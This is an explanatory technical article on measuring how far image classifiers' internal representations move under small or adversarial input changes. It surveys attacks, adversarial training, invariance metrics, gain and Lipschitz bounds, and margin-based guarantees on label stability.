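# How stable a classifier's internal representation is under small input changes, and whether sparse coding makes it more stable

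## Classifiers, representations and small changes to the input

An image classifier is a program that takes an image as input and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list. The activations in a chosen hidden layer are the network's representation of the image. Altering the image slightly changes the representation, and the size of that change can be measured. Researchers study this because very small alterations can make an accurate classifier fail, and a representation that hardly changes seems like a defence. The claim that sparse coding networks have more stable representations than convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, is based mainly on an experiment that Springer and colleagues published in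 2018.

### Representation and readout

A classifier can be divided into a representation map φ, which turns the input x into a vector z = φ(x), and a readout, which turns z into a label. The readout is often linear. A linear readout has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k, and it chooses the class with the highest score wₖ·z + bₖ.

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) used small networks to classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The first hidden layer turns these into 128 activations, the second turns the 128 into 64, and the readout uses the 64 to compute a score for each of the ten digits. If the second hidden layer is the representation, a slightly smudged 3 gives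 a slightly different list of 64 numbers. The label changes only if the smudge raises another digit's score above the score for 3. The first hidden layer would give a different representation of the same image, so any statement about stability has to specify the layer.

In that network, every activation depends on every pixel. A convolutional network instead uses small filters, often only a few pixels wide. A convolutional layer slides each filter across the image and records how well the patch at each position matches it, using the same weights everywhere. The network then sets negative values to zero, and a pooling layer may keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so a pattern can shift by a pixel without changing the result much. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, and a final readout computes the class scores.

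Sparse coding reconstructs the input by adding together only a few patterns from a learned set, called a dictionary. The sparse code lists the amount of each pattern used, which is zero for most patterns, and serves as the representation.

### The size and the kind of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is a small change added to the input, which turns x into x + δ. Two norms are in common use for its size:

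‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The l2 norm is the length of the vector δ, while the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank changes differently. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an l-infinity size of 0.1 and an l2 size of 2.8, while turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the l-infinity norm by the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. They argued that a classifier should not react to changes that small.

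Perturbations also differ in where they come from. Random noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel, and blur averages neighbouring pixels. Both are corruptions, which are changes not designed to fool a particular network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a widely used test with 15 corruption types at five levels of severity, including several kinds of noise and blur, fog and image compression. One of the 15 stretches or contracts small regions of the image. A slight warp that leaves the class unchanged is called a distortion, and pixel norms describe it poorly. For example, if a thin white line on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, a viewer barely notices, yet the l-infinity norm of the change is as large as it can be.

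An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make a classifier err. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over changes as they might occur in the world, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst change within a size limit. The two can differ greatly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. The digits became hardly readable, but the network still labelled 51% correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

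Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only a linear score w·x with n inputs. If each pixel may change by at most ε, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only about εm√n when the weights are of similar size. With 784 pixels, the attacker's change to the score is about 28 times the typical random one, and this ratio grows with the size of the image. The arithmetic is sound for a linear model, but it is less clear whether it accounts for deep networks, since it assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near the input. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict that assumption, because the network's output changed slope more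 often along the attack direction than along random ones.

### Attacks and adversarial training

The usual attacks rely on the loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class y a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in one step:

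x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel. Taking only the sign moves every pixel by the full allowance ε, up or down. One such step is the best possible attack only if the loss is close to linear over the whole distance ε. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many shorter steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

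Π is projection back into the permitted region. Under an l-infinity limit, if a pixel is more than ε from its original value, Π sets it to the nearest permitted value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated points with higher loss that such a search would miss.

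To use these formulas, an attacker must be able to compute gradients through the network under test. Such an attack is called white-box, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network except, perhaps, its outputs for queries. An attacker without access to the gradients can use a transfer attack, which involves computing the perturbation on one network and trying it on another.

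Perturbations made to fool one network often fool others too, though less reliably. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbed images that fooled one small MNIST network every time. The same images fooled a network with different layer sizes 26% of the time, and a network trained on entirely different digit images 6% of the time. When they enlarged the perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, these figures rose to 98% and 43%, whereas random noise of that size caused under 3% error. Because transfer attacks are less effective, surviving them is weaker evidence for a defence than surviving white-box attacks, which are made using the target network itself. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks and 46% under white-box ones.

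Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each training step an attack perturbs the images, and the network then trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as choosing the weights that minimise the average, over images, of the maximum loss any permitted δ can cause. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training against that attack. Adversarially trained models have since become more robust, but they are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary ones. The most robust classified 93.6% of images correctly when clean and 75.3% under a strong combination of attacks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. On clean images, the best ordinary classifier reaches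 99.5%, and the defended models as a group were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

### Invariance is not robustness

Representation invariance concerns the vector z, while the accuracy figures above concern only labels. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) defines a function f as strictly invariant to a transformation t if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. Trained networks almost never meet that standard, so in practice invariance is a matter of degree, and it always refers to a stated family of changes. A representation can change little under blur but a lot under rotation. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) points out that the choice of family usually depends implicitly on human judgment, because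 researchers pick changes that people consider irrelevant.

Robustness is the degree to which the label stays correct, so unlike stability, it depends on the label being right. A network that labels every image "7" has a perfectly stable output but is wrong on about nine digits in ten. A network can also be relatively robust while its representation is unstable. Ismalej and colleagues trained 45 MNIST networks against three single-step attacks at five strengths. At medium and greater strengths, the networks that lost the least accuracy under the attack they had trained on were also the ones whose representations moved furthest. This is partly because their attack was milder. It lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for the fast gradient sign method at the same nominal ε. The result still shows that high accuracy under attack is not evidence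 of a stable representation.

A representation can also be too invariant. A map that sends every image to the same vector is invariant to every change in the input, but it is useless because the readout cannot tell the classes apart. Networks in practical use have a milder form of this fault. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can be run in reverse, with accuracy on ordinary photographs close to that of standard designs. Its final vector consists of the class scores and a remainder that does not affect the decision. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but produced exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first.

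Such images may lie far from the original, but limiting the size of the change does not remove the problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and networks with too much invariance still classified it as a 3. They also tested a network that was correct on 87% of test digits with a mathematical guarantee that no l-infinity change of up to 0.4 could alter its answer. When they redrew digits by hand within that limit so that people read them as a different number, the network's answer matched people's in only 12% of cases. The guarantee kept the network's answer the same even when the correct answer had changed. A norm measures the size of a change, not its meaning, so a perturbation limit is sensible only if it is too small to allow a change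 in the true class.

The choice of readout involves the same trade-off. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compared the usual linear readout with one that picks the class whose typical representation is nearest. When the representation moved by the same amount, the linear readout's scores nearly always changed by a larger proportion. This made the linear readout easier to attack but better at separating similar classes.

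### Where the question came from

Two older lines of work led to the present question, though their methods are now outdated. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009), Goodfellow, Le and colleagues wanted to evaluate learned features without training a classifier on top. They counted a hidden unit as firing when its activation passed a threshold, which they set so that the unit fired for about 1% of random inputs. They then found the inputs that excited the unit most, transformed them slightly, for instance by taking video frames a fraction of a second earlier or later, and measured how often the unit still fired. The invariance score is this local firing rate divided by the global rate. Dividing by the global rate prevents a unit from scoring high just by firing for every input, since such a unit scores only 1.

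Single-layer networks scored 25.9 without any constraint and 32.4 with the best combination of a sparsity penalty and a penalty on large weights. This is early but weak evidence that sparse coding makes representations more stable. The sparsity penalty only kept average activations low, which is different from computing a sparse code, and the weight penalty contributed to the gain. The score also records whether single units stay on, so it is a poor measure of how far the whole vector moves. Quiroga and colleagues could find only one later group that had used the score.

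The other line began with the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery of the method in the same year, and traces attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004. Alongside the examples, Szegedy and colleagues asked how much each layer could amplify a change. For layer k they looked for a constant Lₖ such that

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖  for all x and r.

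For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix and sets negative values to zero, Lₖ can be the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The product of these constants bounds the whole network. For AlexNet, the best-known image network of the time, the 2013 paper listed a bound of 2.75 for the first layer and between 3 and 11 for each of seven others, which multiply to roughly 790,000. This product is a very poor guide to what the network does to an actual image. The network would reach it only if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most, and nothing forces these directions to line up. The paper stressed that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist.

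## How the movement of a representation is measured

The constants that Szegedy and colleagues listed are upper limits over all possible inputs. To measure how far the representation of a real image moves, researchers run the image through the network twice, once clean and once perturbed, and compare the two activation vectors. The result depends on which layer they read, which perturbations they apply, how they define distance, what scale they compare it with, and whether they report an average or the worst case. Any of these choices can change which of two networks looks more stable.

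### Layer and perturbation

An ordinary distance does not separate predictable from unpredictable changes in a representation, so early convolutional layers can look unstable under shifts although they have lost no information. When an image shifts one pixel to the right, every filter's responses in a convolutional layer shift with it. If a filter gave a response of 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, one activation falls from 1 to 0 and its neighbour rises from 0 to 1, which is a distance of √2. The distance would be the same if the response had jumped to the far corner of the image. A representation that changes predictably with the input, as this one does, is equivariant. Quiroga and colleagues treat invariance as the special case in which the predictable change is no change. A later layer that keeps only each filter's largest response anywhere in the image is invariant to this shift.

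Which network ranks as more stable also depends on the type of perturbation. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied large networks that turn an image into a vector for other programs to use. They scored the vector's movement from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum) and compared versions of Meta's DINO v2 and OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture and size. DINO v2 was more stable under JPEG compression, scoring 0.038 to CLIP's 0.084, but less stable under out-of-focus blur, scoring 0.146 to CLIP's 0.108.

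Attacks with the same nominal limit can produce perturbations of different sizes. Ismalej and colleagues ran two of their attacks with an ε of 8/255. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε. The other attack changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient by ε, and the rest in proportion to their gradients. The average l2 size of the change was 0.67 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.16 for the other attack. The 0.67 is below the 0.88 expected from changing all 784 pixels by ε, because changes that would make black pixels darker are clipped. A comparison is fair only if researchers measure the perturbation after clipping, and then either match the sizes or divide the representation's movement by them.

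Distortions can also be too small to measure well. Software that warps an image has to estimate values between the pixels. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) found that for warps much smaller than a pixel, the result depended on how those values were estimated. The methods agreed once the typical displacement reached about one pixel, so they measured at that size.

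### Distance and scale

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂, but it depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every activation by ten and dividing the readout's weights by ten makes every distance ten times larger without changing the class scores.

Suppose a perturbation moves network A's representation by 2 units and network B's by 0.5. By raw distance, B is more stable. But if the representations of two different clean images typically lie 20 units apart in A and only 1 unit apart in B, the perturbation covers a tenth of the typical distance in A and half of it in B. On that scale, A is more stable. Normalised displacement, which Ismalej and colleagues used for their MNIST networks, makes this correction:

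d = meanᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ + δᵢ) − φ(xᵢ)‖ / medianᵢⱼ ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)‖

A value of 1 means that the perturbation moves an image about as far as the distance to a typical other image. Another option is to divide by the spread of the activations around the average clean representation μ:

d′ = √( meanᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ + δᵢ) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / meanᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − μ‖² )

The mean squared distance between two randomly drawn images is twice their mean squared distance from μ. Replacing an image with an unrelated one therefore gives about 1.41 (√2) on this measure rather than 1, so numbers from the two formulas are not directly comparable.

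Both denominators depend on the test images as well as on the network. Photographs of faces resemble one another more than photographs of a thousand kinds of object, so the typical distance between them is likely to be smaller, and the same movement looks larger relative to that distance. This limits how far we can generalise from distances measured on faces alone, as in the experiment in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018).

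Quiroga and colleagues apply the same idea to one unit at a time. They arrange the unit's activations in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation, for example 16 rotations. The variance along a row comes from transforming one image, and the variance down a column comes from changing the image. Their measure is the average row variance divided by the average column variance. It is 0 for an invariant unit, and 1 if transforming an image changes the activation as much as replacing the image does.

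A dead unit never responds, so both variances are 0 and their ratio is undefined. Quiroga and colleagues set the ratio to 1 as a compromise, which keeps the unit from counting as perfectly invariant. The ratio can also be infinite. For example, if every image has a black border, a unit at the edge may have a constant output until a shift brings part of the object into its receptive field.

That rule covers units that are silent for every image. In a sparse code, most units are silent for any one image but active for some others, so counting unchanged units can overstate invariance. Suppose a code has 1,000 units, of which 50 are active with a value of 1. If a perturbation switches those 50 off and 50 others on, 900 activations stay the same. The count would give 90% invariance, although the two codes share no active units and are as far apart as such codes can be. *Robustness to Transformations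 Across Categories* (2020) avoids this by measuring invariance only in units that are active for the image, since only their invariance can help the classifier.

Averaging only the highest-scoring units can also inflate a result. *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) used the firing-rate score from 2009 and reported the average score of the top 20% of units. Researchers usually justify such a selection by arguing that different units may be invariant to different transformations. Quiroga and colleagues grant that this may be true for some datasets and models, but object that the 2009 paper offered no support for it and no method for choosing the percentage.

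Petrini and colleagues chose a different denominator, because they wanted to know whether networks are more stable under distortions than under other changes of the same size. Their index is

R = median ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

where f is the network's output or a hidden layer, τx is a warped image, and η is random noise whose l2 size equals the average pixel change that the warps cause. They preferred the median because it better reflects typical values. If nine images move by 0.1 and one moves by 10, the mean is 1.09 and the median is 0.1.

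Untrained networks had an R of about 1. After training, modern convolutional networks mostly had an R between 0.01 and 0.1. Since R uses squared distances, warps moved their output between a tenth and a third as far as noise did. In a simple fully connected network, R rose above 1 during training. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between R and test error was 0.97, whereas stability under warps alone did not correlate strongly with test error. This is good evidence that R tracks something that matters for accuracy, but weaker evidence that this is stability, because R falls both when a network's output moves less under warps and when it moves more under noise.

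### Cosine distance and the properties of a metric

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two vectors. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so rescaling all activations has no effect. However, a large component that all the vectors share can hide the differences between them. The vectors (10, 0) and (10, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even if the readout relies entirely on the second number to separate two classes. Cosine similarity is also undefined when either vector is all zeros, which can happen with the sparse code of a blank image.

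Liu and colleagues listed five properties that a robustness metric should have, for models whose output vectors all have length 1. The metric should lie between 0 and 1, with larger values for less robust models. Allowing more perturbations should never lower it. It should be 0 if every perturbed version of an image has the same vector as the original, and 1 if some of the perturbed vectors are spread so evenly that they add up to zero. Finally, rotating the whole space should not change it. They then tested a metric based on the least similar pair among the vectors v₁, v₂, … of an image's perturbed versions:

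R_cos = (1 − min cos(vⱼ, vₖ)) / 2

This metric has every property except the one about evenly spread vectors. Three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another add up to zero, but the cosine between any two of them is −0.5, so the metric gives 0.75 instead of 1. It reaches 1 only when two vectors point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues proved that no increasing function of the metric that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 can fix this. For vectors of length 1, half the largest Euclidean distance is one such function, the square root of R_cos, and it gives 0.87 in the example. They propose DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the perturbed vectors, which has all five properties.

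The fault matters little in practice, because none of the nine kinds of image edit in the study spread the vectors that evenly, and both metrics led to the same conclusions. The requirement that adding perturbations should never lower the value matters more. It rules out averages, because adding mild perturbations lowers an average. It also makes the result depend on how many versions of each image the researchers try. For JPEG compression, DivergenceRadius levelled off at about five quality settings when they were evenly spaced, and at about 20 when they were random.

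Across image edits, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as DivergenceRadius rose. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier built on CLIP labelled 68.4% of clean test images correctly, and 59.0% after an edit that imitates frosted glass. The study did not cover adversarial perturbations, for which the relation may be different.

The close match between cosine and Euclidean distance also depends on the vectors having length 1. Many hidden layers do not fix the length of their vectors, so a perturbation can change a vector's length, and with it the class scores, while the cosine distance stays at 0.

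### Neighbours and whole sets of points

Nearest-neighbour recovery does not require distances to be scaled. For each perturbed image, researchers find the k clean images with the closest representations and report how often the image's own clean version is among them. The measure detects only movements that are large compared with the distances between images. Under a weak attack, the representations in Ismalej and colleagues' undefended networks moved by 7% of the typical distance between images, yet recovery with k = 10 was 100%. A low value can also be harmless, because in a tightly clustered class, a short movement may leave ten other images of that class closer to the perturbed image than its own clean version is.

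Ismalej and colleagues measured recovery on the 64 raw activations and on a map designed to compress them into three coordinates while keeping neighbours together. For an undefended network under a stronger attack, recovery was 87% on the raw activations and 25% on the compressed map. The network, images and attack were the same in both cases, so researchers who report such a figure need to state which space they measured it in.

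Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of a whole set of images before and after a perturbation. Let A be a table of clean activations with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Ã be the same table for the perturbed images. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖AᵀÃ‖²_F / ( ‖AᵀA‖_F · ‖ÃᵀÃ‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of points have the same arrangement up to a rotation and a uniform change of size.

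Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used CKA to study typing errors and other changes to language models' input text, and they took precautions that also apply to images. A few units with very large variance can dominate the result, so they removed the five most variable ones. The rows of the two tables must also correspond. A typing error can change how a model splits text into tokens, the short pieces that it processes, so the fiftieth row may belong to different words in the two tables. Chan and colleagues warn that in such cases a low CKA reflects both real change and misalignment.

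The following table shows how the measures behave in three artificial cases. In the first, the perturbation doubles every vector. In the second, it adds the same fixed vector to all of them. In the third, the representation is the same for every input.

| Measure | Every vector doubles | One fixed vector added to all | Constant representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | length of the original vector | length of the added vector | 0 |
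| Normalised displacement | above 0 | above 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| Cosine distance | 0 | usually above 0 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour recovery | can fall | can fall | depends on the rule for ties |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | undefined (0/0) |

Fog could realistically shift every image's representation by the same vector. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the clean and foggy representations would then remain at 1, but a linear readout might assign most of the foggy images to one class.

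### Invariances shared by two networks

All these measures require researchers to choose a family of perturbations. Nanda and colleagues proposed deriving the family from a second network instead. Their measure, Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR), starts with a reference network m₁ and a batch of images X. For each image x, gradient descent alters an image of random pixels until m₁ gives it almost the same representation as x. The results form a second batch X′, which m₁ can barely tell apart from X. Nanda and colleagues then feed both batches to the network under study, m₂, and calculate

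STIR(m₂ | m₁) = the average of CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′)) over several batches X′.

A high value means that m₂ is also invariant to the changes that leave m₁'s representation the same.

Two networks can have high CKA on ordinary test images, meaning that they arrange the images almost identically, and still differ in which changes they are invariant to. Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For two ordinarily trained networks, CKA was 0.97, but STIR, which measures shared invariance, was only 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. For two adversarially trained networks, CKA was 0.94 and STIR was 0.93 and 0.94.

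STIR depends on which network is the reference, because one network can have all of another's invariances plus additional ones. A constant network is invariant to every input change, so it shares all the invariances of any other network, but the other network need not share all of the constant network's. When Nanda and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, STIR was 0.51 with the adversarially trained network as the reference and 0.41 with the ordinary one.

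They also tried a worst-case version, in which gradient descent keeps m₁'s representations together while driving m₂'s apart. STIR then fell below 0.1 for every pair, even for the two adversarially trained networks that had scored above 0.9. They abandoned this version because it could not distinguish between networks, but the low scores still show that the averages describe typical members of a very large set of images, not the most damaging ones.

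STIR has two limitations as a measure of stability under small perturbations. It relies on CKA, so it does not register a movement that all images share. Its search also starts from random pixels, so x′ may look nothing like x. STIR measures whether networks have the same invariances, not whether either network is stable when an image changes slightly. Networks with similar robustness can also have different invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with three methods of adversarial training that gave similar accuracy under attack, but most pairs had a STIR of only about 0.5.

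### Gain, random noise and the worst direction

For very small changes, the Jacobian describes the movement completely. It is the matrix J of partial derivatives ∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ at the image x, so that

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ

The gain in the direction of a unit vector u is ‖Ju‖. The matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which are the gains along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and σ₁ is the highest gain in any direction. Random noise that favours no direction has a root-mean-square gain of

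√( (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / n )

Suppose the input has 100 dimensions, with a gain of 5 in one direction and 0.1 in each of the other 99. The root-mean-square gain is √((25 + 99 × 0.01)/100), or about 0.51. Random noise spreads over all 100 directions, so typically only about a tenth of its length lies along the sensitive one. An attacker can put the whole perturbation along that direction and get a gain of 5, almost ten times the root-mean-square value. Testing more random directions is unlikely to reveal this gain, since fewer than one in a million has a gain of even 2.5. In general, for an input with n dimensions, the worst gain can exceed the root-mean-square gain by a factor of up to √n, the same factor as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues.

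So stability under noise is poor evidence of stability under attack. Chan and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-2, an early language model. They replaced tokens at the same positions in a text with either random tokens or tokens that the gradient marked as likely to raise the loss. The gradient-chosen tokens changed the model's internal activations more than the random ones did.

To find σ₁, researchers can start with a random direction and repeatedly multiply it by J and then by its transpose, which turns it towards the most sensitive direction. The result holds only for an infinitesimal change. For example, a unit with the activation max(0, 50x − 5) has a gain of 0 at x = 0, but raising x to 0.2 raises the activation to 5, which is 25 times the change in the input. For perturbations of a realistic size, researchers can instead use gradient ascent to look for the permitted δ that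 makes ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ largest. The search has to start from a small random δ, because the gradient of the squared distance is zero at δ = 0. It can miss the worst case, so it gives only a lower bound on the largest movement.

The Lipschitz constant limits how far a representation can move for an input change of a given size. It is the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs near a given image. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, bounds the constant of a whole network by the product of its layers' constants, as Szegedy and colleagues did. This bound can be much larger than the true constant. If one layer multiplies the two coordinates of its input by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the product of the layers' constants is 100. The two layers together leave the input unchanged,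 so the true constant is 1.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured how stability changes from layer to layer in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For a single feature z, they took the ratio

‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

where h(x) is a corrupted version of the image and ẑ is the feature's value for it. They count a feature as robust if the ratio is below a threshold γ. Under random noise and under fog, the share of robust features was high in the first stage of the network and fell steadily in deeper ones. The other 13 corruptions that they tested gave a similar pattern. They call the ratio a local Lipschitz constant, but one corrupted image can only give a lower limit on that constant.

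The trend does not establish that deeper layers are less stable, because the ratio divides by the change in the image rather than by the typical distance between images in that layer. Unless the normalised norm that Yang and colleagues use also removes each layer's scale, a layer with larger activations would have fewer robust features even if its relative movement were the same. Petrini and colleagues found that their index improved with depth in trained networks. The two findings are compatible, since deeper layers may amplify both warps and noise, but noise more.

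Yang and colleagues also tested whether the ratio matters for classification. They ranked the first-stage features by their average ratio, kept either the more stable or the less stable half, set the others to zero, and trained a new linear readout on clean images. The gap between accuracy on clean and corrupted images was smaller with the more stable half under all 15 corruptions. This is better evidence than a correlation because they intervened on the features. However, the gap can also shrink when accuracy on clean images is low, so it is an imperfect measure.

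The choice of distance affected the results of a training method that selects stable features. An unmodified ResNet-18 correctly classified 69.2% of clean images and 32.9% of corrupted ones. Selecting features by l1 distance, the sum of absolute differences, changed these figures to 67.4% and 36.8%, while using centered kernel alignment (CKA) changed them to 68.6% and 34.8%.

### A control with inputs that change class

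In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) designed metrics that separate invariance from loss and accuracy. This lets researchers study invariance on its own, but a useless network can get an excellent score. For example, a constant representation has a Euclidean distance, a cosine distance and a gain of 0. Its DivergenceRadius is also 0, because none of the five properties that Liu and colleagues require involves comparing different images.

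Training for stability alone pushes a network towards this outcome. Liu and colleagues retrained CLIP to make the vectors of clean and perturbed versions of an image more similar. A second term in the loss kept the vectors of clean images close to those of the original model. Without that term, the vectors became more stable but the model became less useful.

A measurement of stability needs a control, which is how far the representation moves when the input's class changes. Suppose noise moves network C's representation by 0.1 and network D's by 0.01, while a change of class moves C's by 10 and D's by 0.02. D is ten times as stable as C by raw distance. But noise moves D's representation half as far as a change of class does, and C's only a hundredth as far.

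*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) uses a related ratio for networks that score how alike two images are. The ratio is the average similarity of video frames at most five frames apart, divided by the average similarity of all pairs of frames, including pairs from different videos. A network that gives every pair the same score has a ratio of 1, however high that score is. In the network studied, the ratio rose from the lower layers to the top.

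Normalised displacement includes part of this control, because about 90% of random pairs differ in class when there are ten classes of equal size. But two random images usually differ by far more than a small perturbation. A representation can keep such pairs far apart and still not move when a small change turns a 3 into a 5. A useful representation should move when the class changes, even if the new input is no further from the original than the perturbed inputs are. A stricter control tests this with inputs such as the digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew by hand within an l-infinity limit.

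## When a stable representation gives a stable label

When the representation moves, the label changes only if the representation crosses the readout's boundary between two classes. For a linear readout, the distance to that boundary can be calculated from the class scores and the weights. This distance is how far the representation can move without changing the label.

### The margin inequality

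Suppose a linear readout labels an image correctly as class c. Its lead over another class k is

gₖ = (w_c − wₖ)·z + (b_c − bₖ)

and the margin m is the smallest of these leads. If a perturbation moves the representation from z to z + v, the lead over class k changes by (w_c − wₖ)·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most ‖w_c − wₖ‖ ‖v‖. Let D be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Every lead then stays at or above m − D‖v‖, so the label cannot change while

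‖v‖ < m / D

With a margin of 1.2 and a D of 2, the limit is 0.6. A movement of 0.5 reduces the lead by at most 1.0, so the correct class stays ahead by at least 0.2. A movement of 0.6 can produce a tie, but only if it points in the exact direction from the correct class's weight vector to that of a rival class 2 away.

Unlike raw distances, the ratio D‖v‖/m does not depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying the activations by a constant and dividing the weights by it changes D and ‖v‖ by opposite factors and leaves the margin m the same. Normalised displacement is also independent of scale, but it compares the movement with the distance to other images and does not measure how close the boundary is.

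Treating each rival class separately gives a more exact limit, the smallest value of gₖ / ‖w_c − wₖ‖. Suppose the second-placed class scores 1.2 below the winner and their weight vectors are 1 apart, while the third-placed class scores 1.6 below the winner and their weight vectors are 2 apart. The boundary with the second-placed class is 1.2 away and the boundary with the third is 0.8 away, so the exact limit is 0.8. The simpler rule gives 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses the exact distance as the margin in the representation, and notes that it is proportional to the ordinary margin if all the weight vectors are equally far apart. *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (2022) uses the simpler rule, with the largest weight distance, to derive a guarantee about the label from a bound on how far a sparse code moves.

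Both versions need a bound on gain before they can limit the change in the input. If the representation moves at most three times as far as the input, a limit of 0.6 on the representation's change becomes a limit of 0.2 on the input's change. This can be too cautious, because the readout may not use the direction with the highest gain. For a representation that is a linear function of the input, z = Wx, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) bounds both steps together. The label cannot change under an l-infinity perturbation of size ε if every lead gₖ exceeds ε‖Wᵀ(w_c − wₖ)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If W stretches one coordinate by a factor of ten but the readout gives that coordinate the same weight for every class, the stretching does not affect this bound.

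The class scores can serve as the representation. The readout then only picks the largest score, and any two of its weight vectors are √2 apart. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves directly for this case that a label can change only if the margin is at most √2 times the movement of the scores.

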